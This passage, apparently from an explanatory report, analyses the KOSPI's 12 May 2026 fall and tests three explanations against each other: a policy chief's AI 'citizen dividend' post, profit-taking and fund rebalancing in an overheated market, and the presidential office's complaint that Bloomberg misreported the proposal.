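But Pástor and Veronesi's next paper, *Political Uncertainty and Risk Premia*, fits the South Korean case less well. It found that political uncertainty adds more to the risk premium when the economy is weak. Governments are more likely to replace bad policies in a slump, which gives shareholders a kind of insurance, and political uncertainty makes that insurance less valuable. Shareholders need the insurance less in a boom, so political uncertainty should add less to the risk premium. South Korea's chip industry was having its best year ever. The theory gives good reasons to expect a sudden drop in share prices on surprising news, but weaker reasons to expect a large, lasting increase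 in the risk premium.

Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index of policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. In their 2016 paper *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, they found that a higher index goes with more volatile share prices and with less investment and hiring in industries that depend heavily on government, such as defence and health care. The memory chip industry was not an obvious example before May 2026, when a policy chief's proposal to share out the gains from chips made it look slightly more dependent on government.

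A lasting rise in the risk premium is hard to believe, because the KOSPI closed at a record the day after the fall. De Palmas herself wrote on 15 May that optimism remained "firmly in place", and JPMorgan was among the banks that thought the index might reach 10,000. Kim's clarification may have removed the uncertainty almost as soon as it appeared, but in that case the premium rose only briefly, which would explain very little of a 5% fall.

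### Italy's tax on bank profits

Italy gives a cleaner example of how shares respond to a windfall tax. On the evening of 7 August 2023, the Italian government unexpectedly announced a one-off 40% tax on part of the extra income banks were earning from higher interest rates. The next day Italian bank shares fell about 7%, and Intesa Sanpaolo, the country's largest bank, lost more than 8%.

The banks lost around 9 billion euros in market value, although the government reportedly expected to collect less than 3 billion from the tax. If investors had believed the tax would be imposed only once, the banks should have lost roughly what they would have to pay. The larger fall suggests investors thought the government might tax the banks again, or that they demanded a higher return for owning Italian bank shares.

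The Italian finance ministry then said, late on 8 August, that it would cap the tax at 0.1% of a bank's assets. Bank shares recovered part of their losses the following day. The government later changed the cap and let banks avoid the tax by adding two and a half times its amount to their reserves. Nearly all the large banks did so, and the tax raised almost nothing.

Italy's case closely resembles Bloomberg's account of Seoul, in which an official surprised investors with an idea about excess profits, prices dropped, the government narrowed the idea, and prices partly recovered. Italy's case also shows that investors can lose a lot of money on paper over a tax that companies never pay.

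But Italy's ministers had approved a tax with a rate and a list of companies that would have to pay it, while Kim's Facebook post contained neither. If that tax lowered Italian bank shares by about 7%, it would be surprising for a vague suggestion to lower the whole South Korean market by nearly as much. A 2.3% fall in the chipmakers' shares, about a third of the Italian banks' loss, is more plausible.

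The losses were also more concentrated in Italy. The main Milan index fell by about 2% on 8 August, much less than bank shares did. In Seoul, Samsung and SK hynix fell by about as much as the KOSPI. If investors had mainly feared a windfall tax on chips, the two chipmakers should have done clearly worse than the rest of the market.

### Doubts about the shareholder reforms

Investors might also have worried that a government willing to share out the gains from AI would lose interest in protecting shareholders. Even without a new tax, this worry could have lowered Korean share prices to the extent that trust in the government's reforms had raised them.

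Some of the talk of redistribution probably did frighten investors. Jones's *Explaining South Korea's Stock Market Boom* attributes the rally to three causes, mainly demand for AI chips but also corporate reform and the rapid growth of leveraged funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply gains and losses. Foreign investors were watching whether the reforms would continue. In The Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Investors See Clear Change in Korean Stock Market*, Nana Li, who sits on a policy committee of the International Corporate Governance Network, an investors' association, discusses the changes they had noticed. The article warns that the Korea discount will be hard to remove unless the government keeps up its efforts and companies change how they behave.

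Foreign investors had some reason to expect a reversal. In August 2025 the Korea Corporate Governance Forum, which campaigns for shareholders' rights, held a press briefing on the market's reputation abroad. The forum's chairman, Namuh Rhee, said foreign investors' "wall of distrust" was "beyond imagination", The Asia Business Daily reported. Rhee blamed some 20 years of disappointments, including reversed amendments to commercial law and bans on short selling (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). He said Japan had worked steadily on its own market for more than a decade.

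Investors with that history in mind could read Kim's post as the start of another reversal.

Small doubts about the reforms would have been enough to move the market. The KOSPI had risen to about 22 times earnings, from a historical average of roughly 11. Suppose the reforms were responsible for half of that increase, or 5.5 points. A 5.1% fall in the index lowers the multiple from 22 to about 20.9, so investors would only have had to write off a fifth of the value they had attributed to the reforms. Writing off less than a tenth would explain the fall at the close. Half is a high estimate if AI was the main cause of the rally, as Jones believes. If the reforms account for a quarter of the increase, those fractions double.

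Doubt about reform would also have hurt companies outside the chip industry, so it fits the broad fall better than fear of a chip tax does. The securities firms, which had a lot to lose if investors became disenchanted with South Korean shares, fell by more than 6%.

However, Kim had not suggested changing any of the new laws, and a government can keep them all while paying citizens from tax revenue. Investors would have had to infer a change of attitude from one post, and it is hard to see why they would do so at 10 a.m. and then pay record prices the next day.

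### Could a dividend be good for shareholders?

In a column republished by the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion disputed this argument's assumption that redistribution is bad for shareholders. She agreed that Kim's proposal was "certainly badly timed" for the chipmakers, which were still proving that the boom would last. But she argued that if AI makes a few companies very rich while many people lose their jobs, a dividend would seem a small burden compared with the populist backlash that might otherwise follow.

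Thorbecke pointed out that the idea was not radical. OpenAI had recommended a public wealth fund in April 2026 that could pay money directly to citizens, and Alaska already shares its oil wealth through a fund. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested some kind of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) funded by taxes on AI companies. Investors in the AI boom had therefore heard about redistribution many times, often from the people whose companies they were buying, so the idea alone is less likely to have shocked them. Hearing it from an official who could influence tax policy was more unusual.

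In her argument, the dividend works like insurance, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose investors see a 30% chance that an angry public will eventually force a permanent 23% tax on the chipmakers. If a dividend paid from excess tax revenue reduces that chance to 20%, it raises the value of the two companies by about 2.3% and the KOSPI by about 1%, at no cost to shareholders. Investors who reasoned this way would have bought shares after reading Kim's post.

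Applying this to South Korea raises two difficulties. First, Thorbecke herself cites a Pew survey in which only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with half of Americans. Insurance against a backlash is worth less where a backlash is less likely, although the Samsung dispute shows that people can like AI and still want more of the money from it. Second, a dividend might make a windfall tax more likely, because the chipmakers would be the obvious source of money once the excess tax revenue ran out.

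## The case that investors were taking profits in an overheated market

Most Korean brokerages attributed the fall of 12 May mainly to profit-taking and did not cite Kim's post as a cause. Profit-taking means selling after a rise to lock in gains, without any change of view about the company.

Investors had large profits to take. The KOSPI rose 31% in April, according to Financial News (2026), and another 18.5% in the first five sessions of May. Over those five sessions, Samsung gained 29% and SK hynix 46%.

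Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Investment & Securities, told Financial News that chip and car shares had carried the index towards 8,000 before a sudden wave of selling after 10 a.m. He attributed the partial recovery to bargain hunting by investors who thought the drop had gone too far, whereas Bloomberg credited Kim's clarification.

Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities blamed the fall on the market's heavy concentration in chip shares. She told Korea Economic Daily that prices had risen too far too fast and that fear of missing out had drawn in more buyers. From the start of May to the day before the fall, only two of 26 industries, chips and cars, had beaten the KOSPI.

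Financial News (2026) reported at the time that Han warned on 4 May, a week before Kim's post, that the market might need to take a breather after its surge. She also expected it to keep setting records afterwards, which it did. Brokerages earn money when people trade, and "a healthy pause" is more comfortable to tell clients about than "political risk", but Han was not reacting to Kim's post when she gave this warning.

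### Iran, interest rates and inflation

Yang Ji-hwan, head of research at Daishin Securities, gave Seo two reasons from outside South Korea. Talks between the United States and Iran had stalled, and long-term bond yields in the United States and Japan had surged. Higher yields make safe bonds more attractive compared with shares. Yang added that foreigners seemed keener to lock in gains because the index had risen so much that month.

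Investors were also waiting for the American consumer price figures for April. High inflation would have made interest rate cuts less likely, so some investors may have wanted to own fewer shares when the figures came out.

These worries help explain why foreigners wanted to sell that week, but they don't explain very well why the index dropped so quickly that morning. By 10 a.m., investors already knew that the talks had stalled and that the inflation figures were coming.

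The KOSPI's reversal on 7 May, when foreigners began their run of selling, was much like the one on 12 May. The index passed 7,500 for the first time, then began falling about 20 minutes after the open and dropped back to the 7,300s as foreigners sold, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index Reverses After Surpassing 7,500 for the First Time Ever* (2026). On 12 May it turned just below 8,000, and on 15 May it fell after crossing 8,000. So three times in seven sessions, the KOSPI reached or neared a round number early in the day and then dropped. Many investors plan to sell at round numbers, and the first of these reversals came four days before Kim wrote anything.

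On 7 May, however, foreigners sold more than 7 trillion won of shares, more than on 12 May, yet the index closed at a record 7,490, as Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index Rebounds to a Record High, Closes at 7,490* (2026) reports. South Korean individuals and institutions bought enough to push it back up. Heavy foreign selling was therefore not enough by itself to bring the market down, and the profit-taking account does not yet explain why buyers were less willing on 12 May.

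### Why a fund may have to sell its best shares

Some funds may have sold to rebalance, rather than because of any judgement about South Korea. Many funds limit how much they can hold in one company or country, and a holding that rises faster than the rest of the fund can exceed that limit. The manager then has to sell some of it, however promising it looks.

Suppose a fund can hold at most 10% of its assets in any one company, and it has 100 billion won in SK hynix and 900 billion won in other shares.

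1. SK hynix rises 46%, as it did in early May, and the fund's holding is now worth 146 billion won.
2. The other shares rise 10%, to 990 billion won, so the whole fund is worth 1,136 billion.
3. SK hynix now makes up 12.9% of the fund. The limit allows 113.6 billion won.
4. The manager has to sell 32.4 billion won of SK hynix, or 22% of the holding.

If a fund manager sells SK hynix shares and spends the money on other Korean shares, SK hynix should fall relative to the rest of the market. That did not happen on 12 May, when SK hynix fell about as much as the KOSPI and most other shares fell too.

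A limit on a fund's total holdings in South Korea fits what happened on 12 May better. If a global fund wants 10% of its money in South Korea, and Korean shares rise 18.5% while everything else stays flat, Korea's share of the fund grows to 11.6%. To get back to 10%, the fund has to sell 14% of its Korean shares, probably as a basket, and take the money out of the country. Foreigners sold heavily through program trades that day, and the won fell.

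The amounts are plausible too. Foreigners owned roughly 2,500 trillion won of KOSPI shares in mid-May, so their net selling on 12 May came to only about 0.2% of what they held. A small minority of funds could have produced it by rebalancing. (Funds that simply track an index weighted by company size don't need to rebalance when prices rise, because the index changes in the same way.)

MNI (2026), a financial news service, reported in June that analysts attributed the months of foreign selling to rebalancing forced by Samsung's and SK hynix's gains. Foreigners had by then withdrawn about $76 billion from Korean shares that year. Herald Business reported that the industry broadly attributed the selling to profit-taking and rebalancing, and did not think foreigners had become pessimistic.

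South Korea's own National Pension Service was under less pressure to sell. Kim Kyoungeun (2026) reports in *KOSPI's Record-Breaking Plunge Is Due to Supply-and-Demand Issues* that the fund had a grace period on rebalancing until the end of June. Its limits therefore did not force it to sell on 12 May.

Rebalancing explains well why foreigners sold day after day, whether the index rose or fell. It explains a sudden plunge less well, because a manager with a large amount to sell usually spreads the orders out to get a better price.

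### Was the market overheated?

The rally was narrow. About a week after the fall, Lee and Cha calculated in Bloomberg's *Korean Stocks Drop 5% as Chip Slump Fuels Overheating Concerns* that Samsung and SK hynix had produced two-thirds of the KOSPI's gain for the year. Only 33% of the index's stocks were trading above their 50-day average price, down from 70% three weeks earlier. Investors had also borrowed a record amount to buy shares. Mo Young, a portfolio manager in Seoul, told them, "This is a party you want to enjoy while staying near the exit."

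If investors were cashing in their gains on 12 May, the chipmakers should have fallen most, since they had risen most, but battery makers and many other companies fell further. Lee and Cha's figures also help explain this, because they show that some of those shares were expensive relative to earnings. The materials sector, which includes suppliers to electric car makers, was trading at nearly 60 times its expected profits, and the battery-materials company Posco Future M at more than 300 times. Investors who had become nervous about prices had good reason to sell these shares first.

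The market as a whole looked cheap by the same measure. In early June the KOSPI traded at 8.6 times expected profits, below its five-year average of 10 and far below about 20 in Taiwan, according to The Star's *Bulls seek protection in world’s hottest market* (2026). Keun Lee's figure of 22 times earnings is higher mostly because the two figures use different profits. The forecasts that Keun Lee cited put 2026 profits at 2.3 times their 2025 level, and dividing 22 by 2.3 gives about 9.6.

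The KOSPI was expensive relative to companies' past earnings but cheap relative to the earnings analysts expected soon. Prices had risen fast enough that the market could fairly be called overheated, but whether they were too high depended on the chip boom lasting, which Kim's dividend proposal also assumed.

Investors who sold on 12 May were early. The KOSPI rose another 19% to a record 9,114.55 on 22 June (Lee, 2026, *Korea's stock market is missing 'long money'*). By 2 December it was just above 5,400, even after a five-day rally and with a market stabilization fund starting to receive contributions (Choi, 2026, *Kospi extends five-day rally; Morgan Stanley cuts target*). That is 29% below its 12 May close. The later collapse suggests that worries about overheating in May had some basis, although there was a lot of bad news in between.

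### Falls like this were common in 2026

The table lists other large falls of 2026, leaving out the 6.12% loss of 15 May.

| Date | Fall in the KOSPI | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| Early March, over two days | Nearly 20% | Outbreak of war with Iran |
| 8 June | 9.2% | Leveraged funds; US interest rates; doubts about AI investment |
| 23 June | Nearly 10% | SK hynix overtaking Samsung in value; foreign selling; an official warning about leveraged funds |
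| 26 June | 5.81% | Profit-taking in chip shares |
| 2 July | 7.89% | Foreign selling; program trading; leveraged funds |
| 8 July | 5.35% | Leveraged funds; doubts that regulators would rein them in |
| July as a whole | 22% | Fear that the chip cycle had peaked; foreign selling; investors reducing their borrowing |
| 3 August | 5.12% | Profit-taking after a record one-day rise |
| 13 October | More than 5% | Worries about AI and inflation |
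| 25 November | More than 6% | Doubts about AI after a fall in US technology shares |

The market must have lost about 10% on at least one of the two days in March. Its volatility index reached a peak on 5 March, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran (Financial News, 2026). *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (Jun, 2026) covers the fall on 26 June, and *KOSPI slides 5% after record surge, while funds rotate to Kosdaq* (Lee, 2026) covers the one on 3 August. *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off* and *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties*, both from The Korea Herald (2026), cover the two autumn falls.

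July was the KOSPI's worst month since the global financial crisis, according to *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026). The exchange halted trading four times, which it does when the index is down at least 8%. The index jumped about 18% on the last day of the month.

The KOSPI closed more than 5% down at least ten times in about 220 sessions, or roughly once a month, counting 15 May and one day in March. The 12 May loss was much smaller, at 2.29%. The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks sink over 2.5% on chip losses* (2026) reports a slightly larger loss than that on 28 September, when investors took profits on large technology companies after four days of gains.

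Most of these falls came after 12 May, though, when the market had changed in an important way.

### Leveraged funds arrived two weeks later

In late May South Korea allowed exchange-traded funds that multiply the daily gains and losses of a single company's shares. The aim was to give individual investors more choice and stop them buying similar products abroad. The funds are linked to Samsung and SK hynix, and the trading needed to deliver the promised multiple makes price swings bigger.

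A fund designed to deliver twice SK hynix's daily return has to sell after the shares fall and buy after they rise. If investors put in 100 billion won, the fund uses derivatives to get the effect of owning 200 billion won of shares. If SK hynix then falls 10%, the fund loses 20 billion won, leaving investors with 80 billion and the fund with a position of 180 billion. The position should now be 160 billion, twice what investors have left, so the fund has to sell 20 billion won of exposure. After a 10% rise, it would have to buy 20 billion instead. When such funds are large, this trading pushes prices further in the direction they were already going.

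Kim Ji-hyun, an analyst at Daol Investment & Securities, argued that this caused the fall of 8 June. In Financial News' *Did foreigners cause the KOSPI to plunge?* (2026), Kim pointed out that foreigners sold a net 180 billion won that day, very little by 2026 standards, while financial firms that had been buying shares to support the new funds sold 2.5 trillion won. The value of outstanding SK hynix futures contracts fell from 37 trillion won to 10 trillion won in the first ten days of June.

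*Samsung Electronics and SK hynix plunge as KOSPI falls 7.89%* (Choi, 2026) reports that brokerages also blamed the funds for worsening the fall of 2 July. On 8 July the KOSPI lost 5.35% even though foreigners were net buyers for the first time in 14 sessions. Lee Jae-won of Yuanta Securities said in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Fall Further?* (2026) that Korean prices had swung far more than those in other Asian markets since the funds arrived. An official at the Financial Services Commission, the regulator, had denied any link.

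South Korea's new single-stock funds launched after the fall, so they cannot have contributed to it. They also make the market's behavior in the summer a poor guide to what was normal in May.

The days around 12 May are a better comparison. In three of the next five sessions (15, 18 and 19 May), the KOSPI fell about 5% or more below its previous close during trading. It recovered part of the loss on 19 May to close down 3.25%, and Trading Economics' *South Korean Shares Edge Higher* (2026) attributes that day's fall to falling American chip shares and investors locking in profits. Evidently, the index could fall as far as it did on 12 May without a new Facebook post. But the KOSPI had closed higher in all five sessions before 12 May, so someone who blames Kim can reply that the turbulence started the morning after he posted.

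### Does a fall need a trigger?

South Korea's politicians argued about the KOSPI's fall as if it could have only one cause. Song Eon-seok, floor leader of the opposition People Power Party, said that Kim's "anti-market view" had shaken investors. On 14 May Kang Jun-hyun, chief spokesperson of the ruling Democratic Party, called the claim that the proposal had sunk the KOSPI "utterly absurd", according to Financial News' *Ruling Party Says, "It Makes No Sense"* (2026). Kang argued that Kim had only been talking about excess tax revenue. That defends the proposal, but investors who misunderstood it could still have sold.

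A better objection to the brokerages' account is that overheating can make a fall likely in the coming weeks, but it doesn't explain why people sell at a particular moment. The market was just as overheated at 9:30 a.m. as at 10, and nearly as overheated the day before, when it rose sharply.

One reply is that large falls often have no identifiable trigger. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), the economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers looked at the 50 largest daily moves in American share prices between 1946 and 1987. On most of those days, the news that the press gave as the cause was not especially important. Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash of October 1987 and found that the news that mattered most to them was the fall in prices itself. The first sales can frighten other investors into selling, which pushes prices down further.

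Experts also disagreed about what triggered later falls in the Korean market. Han reports that eight heads of research surveyed by the Korea Economic Daily on 8 June mostly blamed American interest rates and worries about AI investment. Four days later, Kim Ji-hyun concluded that there had been no new bad news.

This reply could explain away any fall, including one that did have a trigger, so it is more useful as a warning against assuming that Kim's post caused the drop just because it was the most memorable news at the time.

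Investors may also have sold because of both the overheating and Kim's post. An investor with a 46% gain in two weeks needs little reason to sell, so a rumour that would barely move a calm market could move this one by several per cent. The 10% fall of 23 June may be an example. Byeon Jun-ho of IBK Investment & Securities blamed it on several pressures, including foreign selling and alarm at SK hynix overtaking Samsung as the most valuable company. The Edge Singapore wrote that officials had fuelled it by warning individual investors about leveraged funds. If that warning could help cause a 10% fall in an overheated market, Kim's post could have helped cause a much smaller one.

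## The government's case that misreporting did the damage

By 14 May, the presidential office was arguing that Kim had only suggested how to spend tax revenue, and that Bloomberg had hurt investor sentiment by falsely presenting this as a plan to share out companies' profits.

Bloomberg and the presidential office both said that some investors sold because they believed the government wanted the chipmakers' profits. Bloomberg attributed that belief to Kim's post, while the presidential office blamed Bloomberg's reporting.

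The government took three days to settle on this position, and its statements along the way don't fit together very well.

### 12 May: a personal opinion

Kim clarified his post on Tuesday while, according to Bloomberg, the market was still open. He told some news outlets that the money would come from taxes, not from companies' profits. Traders could read this in Newsquawk's one-line headline, *South Korean policy chief Kim says AI citizen dividend will be from*, which added that the dividend "does not mean a windfall tax".

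The presidential office called the post "a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion or review", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*.

Kim gave up very little, since he kept the dividend and had never explicitly proposed the windfall tax he ruled out. He did change how he described the source of the money. His post had alternated between excess profits and excess tax revenue, and now he mentioned only tax revenue. The presidential office withdrew any suggestion that the government backed the post, without saying whether it favored the idea.

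Neither statement ruled out a future windfall tax. Investors who feared one would have wanted a promise from someone with the power to keep it, ideally with a specific figure, like the cap Italy's finance ministry announced a day after the government announced a bank tax. South Korea had no tax to cap, so officials could only repeat that nobody had proposed one.

### 13 May: the president's version

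On Wednesday President Lee shared on X a news report about opposition lawmaker Park Su-young's criticism of Kim's idea as a "corporate profit distribution system". "Fake news for manipulating public opinion is unacceptable," Lee wrote, as Sung (2026) reports in *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom’s Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits*. He accused some outlets of "malicious fake news", saying they had edited Kim's words into a proposal to distribute companies' excess profits and had continued to do so after Kim explained himself.

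The report he shared was an odd example. Park's description went well beyond what Kim had proposed, but a newspaper doesn't edit Kim's remarks by reporting what an opposition lawmaker says.

Lee also kept more of the idea than his office had the day before, though how much more depends on the translation. In Sung's version, Lee wrote that Kim had meant "a review of a plan to distribute" excess tax revenue to the public. New Kerala's *South Korea President Lee Rejects 'Fake News' Over AI Dividend Remarks*, which relies on The Korea Herald, has almost the same words. Korea Economic Daily's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue* has "a plan to review distributing" the revenue, which is one step further from a decision. But in Asia Business Daily's translation that week, Lee wrote that "the government is reviewing a plan". Korean sentences often leave out the subject,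 so the translators may have had to guess who was reviewing the plan.

In that last version, an English-speaking investor would have read that the government was reviewing the dividend and, a few paragraphs later, that the presidential office had no review under way.

Lee's post also shows how easily a reporter could make an honest mistake. He described the money as excess tax revenue "generated from excess profits in the AI industry", in Sung's translation. If a headline writer cuts the mention of tax revenue to save space, the government appears to be handing out excess profits.

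### 14 May: was anyone reviewing it?

Early on Thursday morning, Ellie Kim (2026) reported in *Presidential Office, Government Begin Review of Windfall Tax Allocation* that formal discussions about the extra revenue had begun. Her government sources said Kim Yong-beom had recently told aides, including the fiscal planning secretary Ryu Deok-hyun, to review options for using it.

That afternoon an official at the presidential office denied a report of this kind. The official said nobody had ordered a review of what to do with the extra tax from the chip boom, but that the government was "continuously discussing" the state of tax revenue and the direction of fiscal investment (Financial News, *Cheong Wa Dae Says Report on Using Semiconductor Windfall Tax Revenue*, 2026).

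The denial is narrow. Officials who discuss how much tax is coming in and where to invest public money are already discussing most of what a review would cover. They also had good reason to discuss these things, because some forecasters expected Samsung and SK hynix alone to pay 120 trillion won in corporate tax in 2026, more than all companies had paid the year before.

The official statements of those three days are consistent if Kim was speaking for himself when he suggested that the government consider a dividend, and nobody had started considering one. But Ellie Kim's sources and one translation of Lee's post suggest that the government was already reviewing the idea, in which case the statements conflict.

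Even on the first reading, "personal opinion" no longer described the idea well after Lee's post. Lee hadn't written that he supported a dividend, but a president who wanted to distance himself from an aide's private idea would probably not have explained it on the aide's behalf. Korea Economic Daily said his intervention had pushed the matter into a broader policy debate.

### The letter to Bloomberg

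The presidential office also wrote to Bloomberg on 14 May, according to The Korea Herald's *Cheong Wa Dae protests Bloomberg’s ‘citizen dividend’ report*. Financial News dates the letter to 15 May, the day officials told reporters about it.

The Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"* reports that the Blue House had "serious concerns" about Bloomberg's coverage, which it said had treated an opinion about using tax revenue as a call to redistribute corporate profits or impose a windfall tax. The Blue House also objected that Bloomberg's reports and editorials showed Kim clarifying his position belatedly, and it demanded a correction and an official apology.

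Bloomberg reported that Kim spoke up after prices had dropped, so the complaint about lateness makes sense only if he had been clear from the start. The office could point out that his original post made the dividend conditional on excess tax revenue.

The office also wrote that Bloomberg's "inaccurate framing has caused market confusion and negatively impacted investor sentiment". It thereby accepted that investors would react badly if they thought the government wanted to take companies' profits. On the same day, the ruling party's chief spokesperson, Kang Jun-hyun, denied that the proposal had caused the KOSPI to fall. The two claims are consistent if the real proposal was harmless and only the false version did damage, but then the government has to show that the false version came from the press.

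### What Bloomberg corrected

Bloomberg had not responded by 15 May. By 21 May it had published a correction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*. The corrected report described Kim's proposal as using "excess tax revenue generated from AI profits" and included the presidential office's position that the proposal was Kim's personal opinion and not official policy.

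Bloomberg's correction changed the detail that mattered most to shareholders, which was whether the proposal could include a new tax. Bloomberg Tax's phrase on 12 May, "taxes on AI profits", left that possibility open, but the corrected phrase rules it out if readers understand excess tax revenue the way Kim did.

The correction also addressed a problem in one of Bloomberg's headlines, which The Asia Business Daily gives as "South Korea Proposes National Dividend Using AI Profits". The proposal came from one official's Facebook post, not from the government.

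However, attentive readers had known most of this for more than a week. Bloomberg's second update, the 12 May version, included Kim's explanation that he wanted to use "excess tax revenue" in its second paragraph. Bloomberg published that update more than a day before the presidential office complained.

The office may not have gotten the rest of what it wanted. The Asia Business Daily mentions no apology and no change to what Bloomberg had written about share prices. Bloomberg could correct its description of the dividend without changing its account of the market.

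Korean newspapers sometimes overstated Bloomberg's claim about the market. The Asia Business Daily reported on 12 May that Bloomberg blamed Kim's remarks for setting off foreign selling and for the KOSPI's whole 2.29% loss. Bloomberg Tax connects his comments only with the fall during the session, part of which the market recovered.

Lee treated the correction as a vindication, writing on X on 21 May that it was "dignified and admirable" to see the press take such pride in accurate journalism. He said a foreign outlet had made clear that Kim was talking about a dividend from excess tax revenue, and he told Korean outlets that refused to correct their own "fabrication and distortion" to follow its example. By then, ten days after Kim's post, the government had disowned the windfall tax and the redistribution of profits and had denied ordering a review, but it had never withdrawn the dividend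 proposal.

### Did Kim write only about tax revenue?

Korea Economic Daily reports that Kim repeatedly wrote of "excess profit" and "surplus earnings" as well as "extra tax revenue", and that this led the opposition and some people in the market to think he wanted to use the chipmakers' profits. In one passage, he argued for using part of the excess profits to support social stability and ease the costs of transition, calling this "not simple redistribution but part of the cost of maintaining the system".

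In its letter, the presidential office claimed that Kim had never advocated a windfall tax, a direct transfer of private companies' earnings, or the redistribution of corporate profits. It was right about the windfall tax and the direct transfer. The claim about redistribution is much harder to defend, since Kim had written about using part of the excess profits and had added that this was more than simple redistribution.

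A defender of Kim can reply that corporate tax is itself a share of profits, so a government that spends the extra tax it collects in a boom is, in a sense, using part of the excess profits without taking anything more from shareholders. This is probably the best reading of the whole post, since Kim had written that there could be no dividend without excess tax revenue. But it requires the reader to remember that condition every time Kim mentions profits.

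Ahn Do-geol, a Democratic Party lawmaker on the National Assembly's finance committee, made a similar defence on Facebook. Ahn wrote that Kim wanted rules in place before a large corporate tax surplus arrived, so that the government wouldn't spend it without any principle. He called the talk of forcing companies to hand over profits "a clear case of shifting the debate", according to Asia Business Daily.

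Some journalists correctly reported on the first day that the money would come from tax revenue. The Korea Herald's *Lee aide suggests sharing AI boom tax windfalls through ‘citizen dividend’* has this in its headline. Financial News (2026) described the scheme at 3:20 p.m. on 12 May as returning excess tax revenue to the public. If Bloomberg has the order of events right, Kim had already clarified his post by then, so the article is weak evidence of how the post read without the clarification. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* has the wrong source in its headline but the correct one in its text.

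The split between buyers and sellers on 12 May fits the government's account. Foreigners, many of whom would have relied on reports in English, were heavy net sellers, while South Korean individuals, who could read the post in Korean, were heavy net buyers. But foreigners had been selling since 7 May, and large funds can easily pay someone to read Korean.

Misreporting and the post itself could also each have caused part of the damage. Suppose an accurate summary would have led investors to see a 5% chance of a permanent 23% windfall tax on Samsung and SK hynix. Because the two companies make up 44% of the KOSPI, the index should then fall by about 0.5%. If a headline about "AI profits" doubles the perceived chance to 10%, the index should fall by about 1%, and misreporting is responsible for half of that. To blame misreporting for all of it, the government would have to argue that an accurate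 summary wouldn't have worried anyone, which is hard to believe given the phrases Kim chose.

### The fight before the local elections

Both parties were already campaigning for the local elections on 3 June, and a South Korean politician voiced the crudest form of the misreading that the government complained about. Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the People Power Party, asked at a campaign event in North Gyeongsang province whether taking and redistributing what companies earn was "something only a communist party would do", according to Asia Business Daily.

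The opposition also criticised the letter to Bloomberg. Jang wrote on 16 May that the real victims were the public and the investors who had lost money. Kim had used the term "excess profits" several times and had held up Norway's fund as a model, so Jang considered his intentions clear, "no matter how much they insist it was a misunderstanding". Financial News' *PPP Slams Blue House Over Bloomberg News Complaint* (2026) reports that Park Choong-kwon, a spokesperson for the party's election campaign, called the distinction between excess profits and excess tax revenue "a petty word game".

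Park was wrong about that. In the earlier example of a country with one chipmaker, the distinction makes a difference of 8 trillion won a year to shareholders. Jang had better evidence, because Kim had used those words, but if Kim had secretly wanted the companies' profits, he would have had no reason to make the dividend depend on tax revenue.

Na Kyung-won, a five-term lawmaker from the same party, argued that the administration had caused the market confusion itself and was taking its anger out on Bloomberg, according to The Korea Herald's *Opposition blasts Lee's office for pressuring Bloomberg*. Her first claim has considerable merit, because Kim wrote the ambiguous post, and the president and his office then described its status in ways that were hard to reconcile. But the market fell on 12 May, before Lee's post and the denial of a review, so these could only have added to the confusion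 later that week.

Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, objected to the concept of excess profits itself. He argued that it would be dangerous to have someone decide which profits are normal and which are excessive. This is a good objection to a windfall tax, but it has less force against a dividend from excess tax revenue, where the government only compares the tax it collected with the tax it budgeted for. However, a finance ministry that underestimates revenue, whether through error or caution, will find "excess" revenue even in an ordinary year.

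The opposition also accused the government of bullying the press. Park said it had silenced the media at home and was now demanding apologies abroad. Jang claimed that South Korean outlets were deleting articles at Lee's slightest remark, though Financial News gives no example from him. Lee had already criticized press coverage in April, when he called award-winning reporting on the Daejang-dong affair, a property scandal from his time as mayor of Seongnam, "a massive act of manipulation" and said the award should be revoked, according to Financial News' *Lee Jae Myung* (2026).

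Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party spokesperson, replied that correcting factual errors was "the government's obvious duty" and that doing so with accurate evidence helped resolve economic uncertainty, according to The Asia Business Daily. Governments often ask for corrections, and this one had a reasonable case about Bloomberg's wording. The demand for an apology is harder to justify because Kim's own wording had made the mistake easy to make.

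Her party was more willing to defend Kim from the press than to adopt his idea. On 12 May she had said the party was "not in a position to discuss it directly yet". Its leader, Jung Cheong-rae, said the next day that it had held no talks with the government about a dividend and that academic research should come first. Kang said on 14 May that there would be plenty of time to discuss it.

Jin Sung-jun, another lawmaker from the president's party, was less cautious. On 14 May, a day after the president had called talk of distributing excess profits fake news, Jin said in a radio interview that AI could bring certain companies and sectors large excess profits, which might widen the gap between rich and poor. He didn't propose a tax, but he said that "how to deal with that is a major task", Financial News reports.

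Some in the ruling party thought the trouble had started with Kim. One official told Asia Business Daily that public posts by senior aides could draw early attention to long-term ideas, but that at a sensitive moment "a single word could be interpreted as a policy signal" and make the market more volatile. The official was asking the government's own people to post more carefully, implying that the press was not the only problem.

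## Whether timing and share prices support any of the three accounts

The three accounts of 12 May differ about what investors knew when they sold, and they imply different patterns of losses across shares. Economists check such claims with an event study, which separates the effect of news from the market's ordinary movement.

### How an event study works

A researcher first fixes the moment when investors could have learned the news, then estimates how the share would have moved anyway, usually from several months of earlier trading. Subtracting this expected return from the actual return leaves the abnormal return:

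Abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

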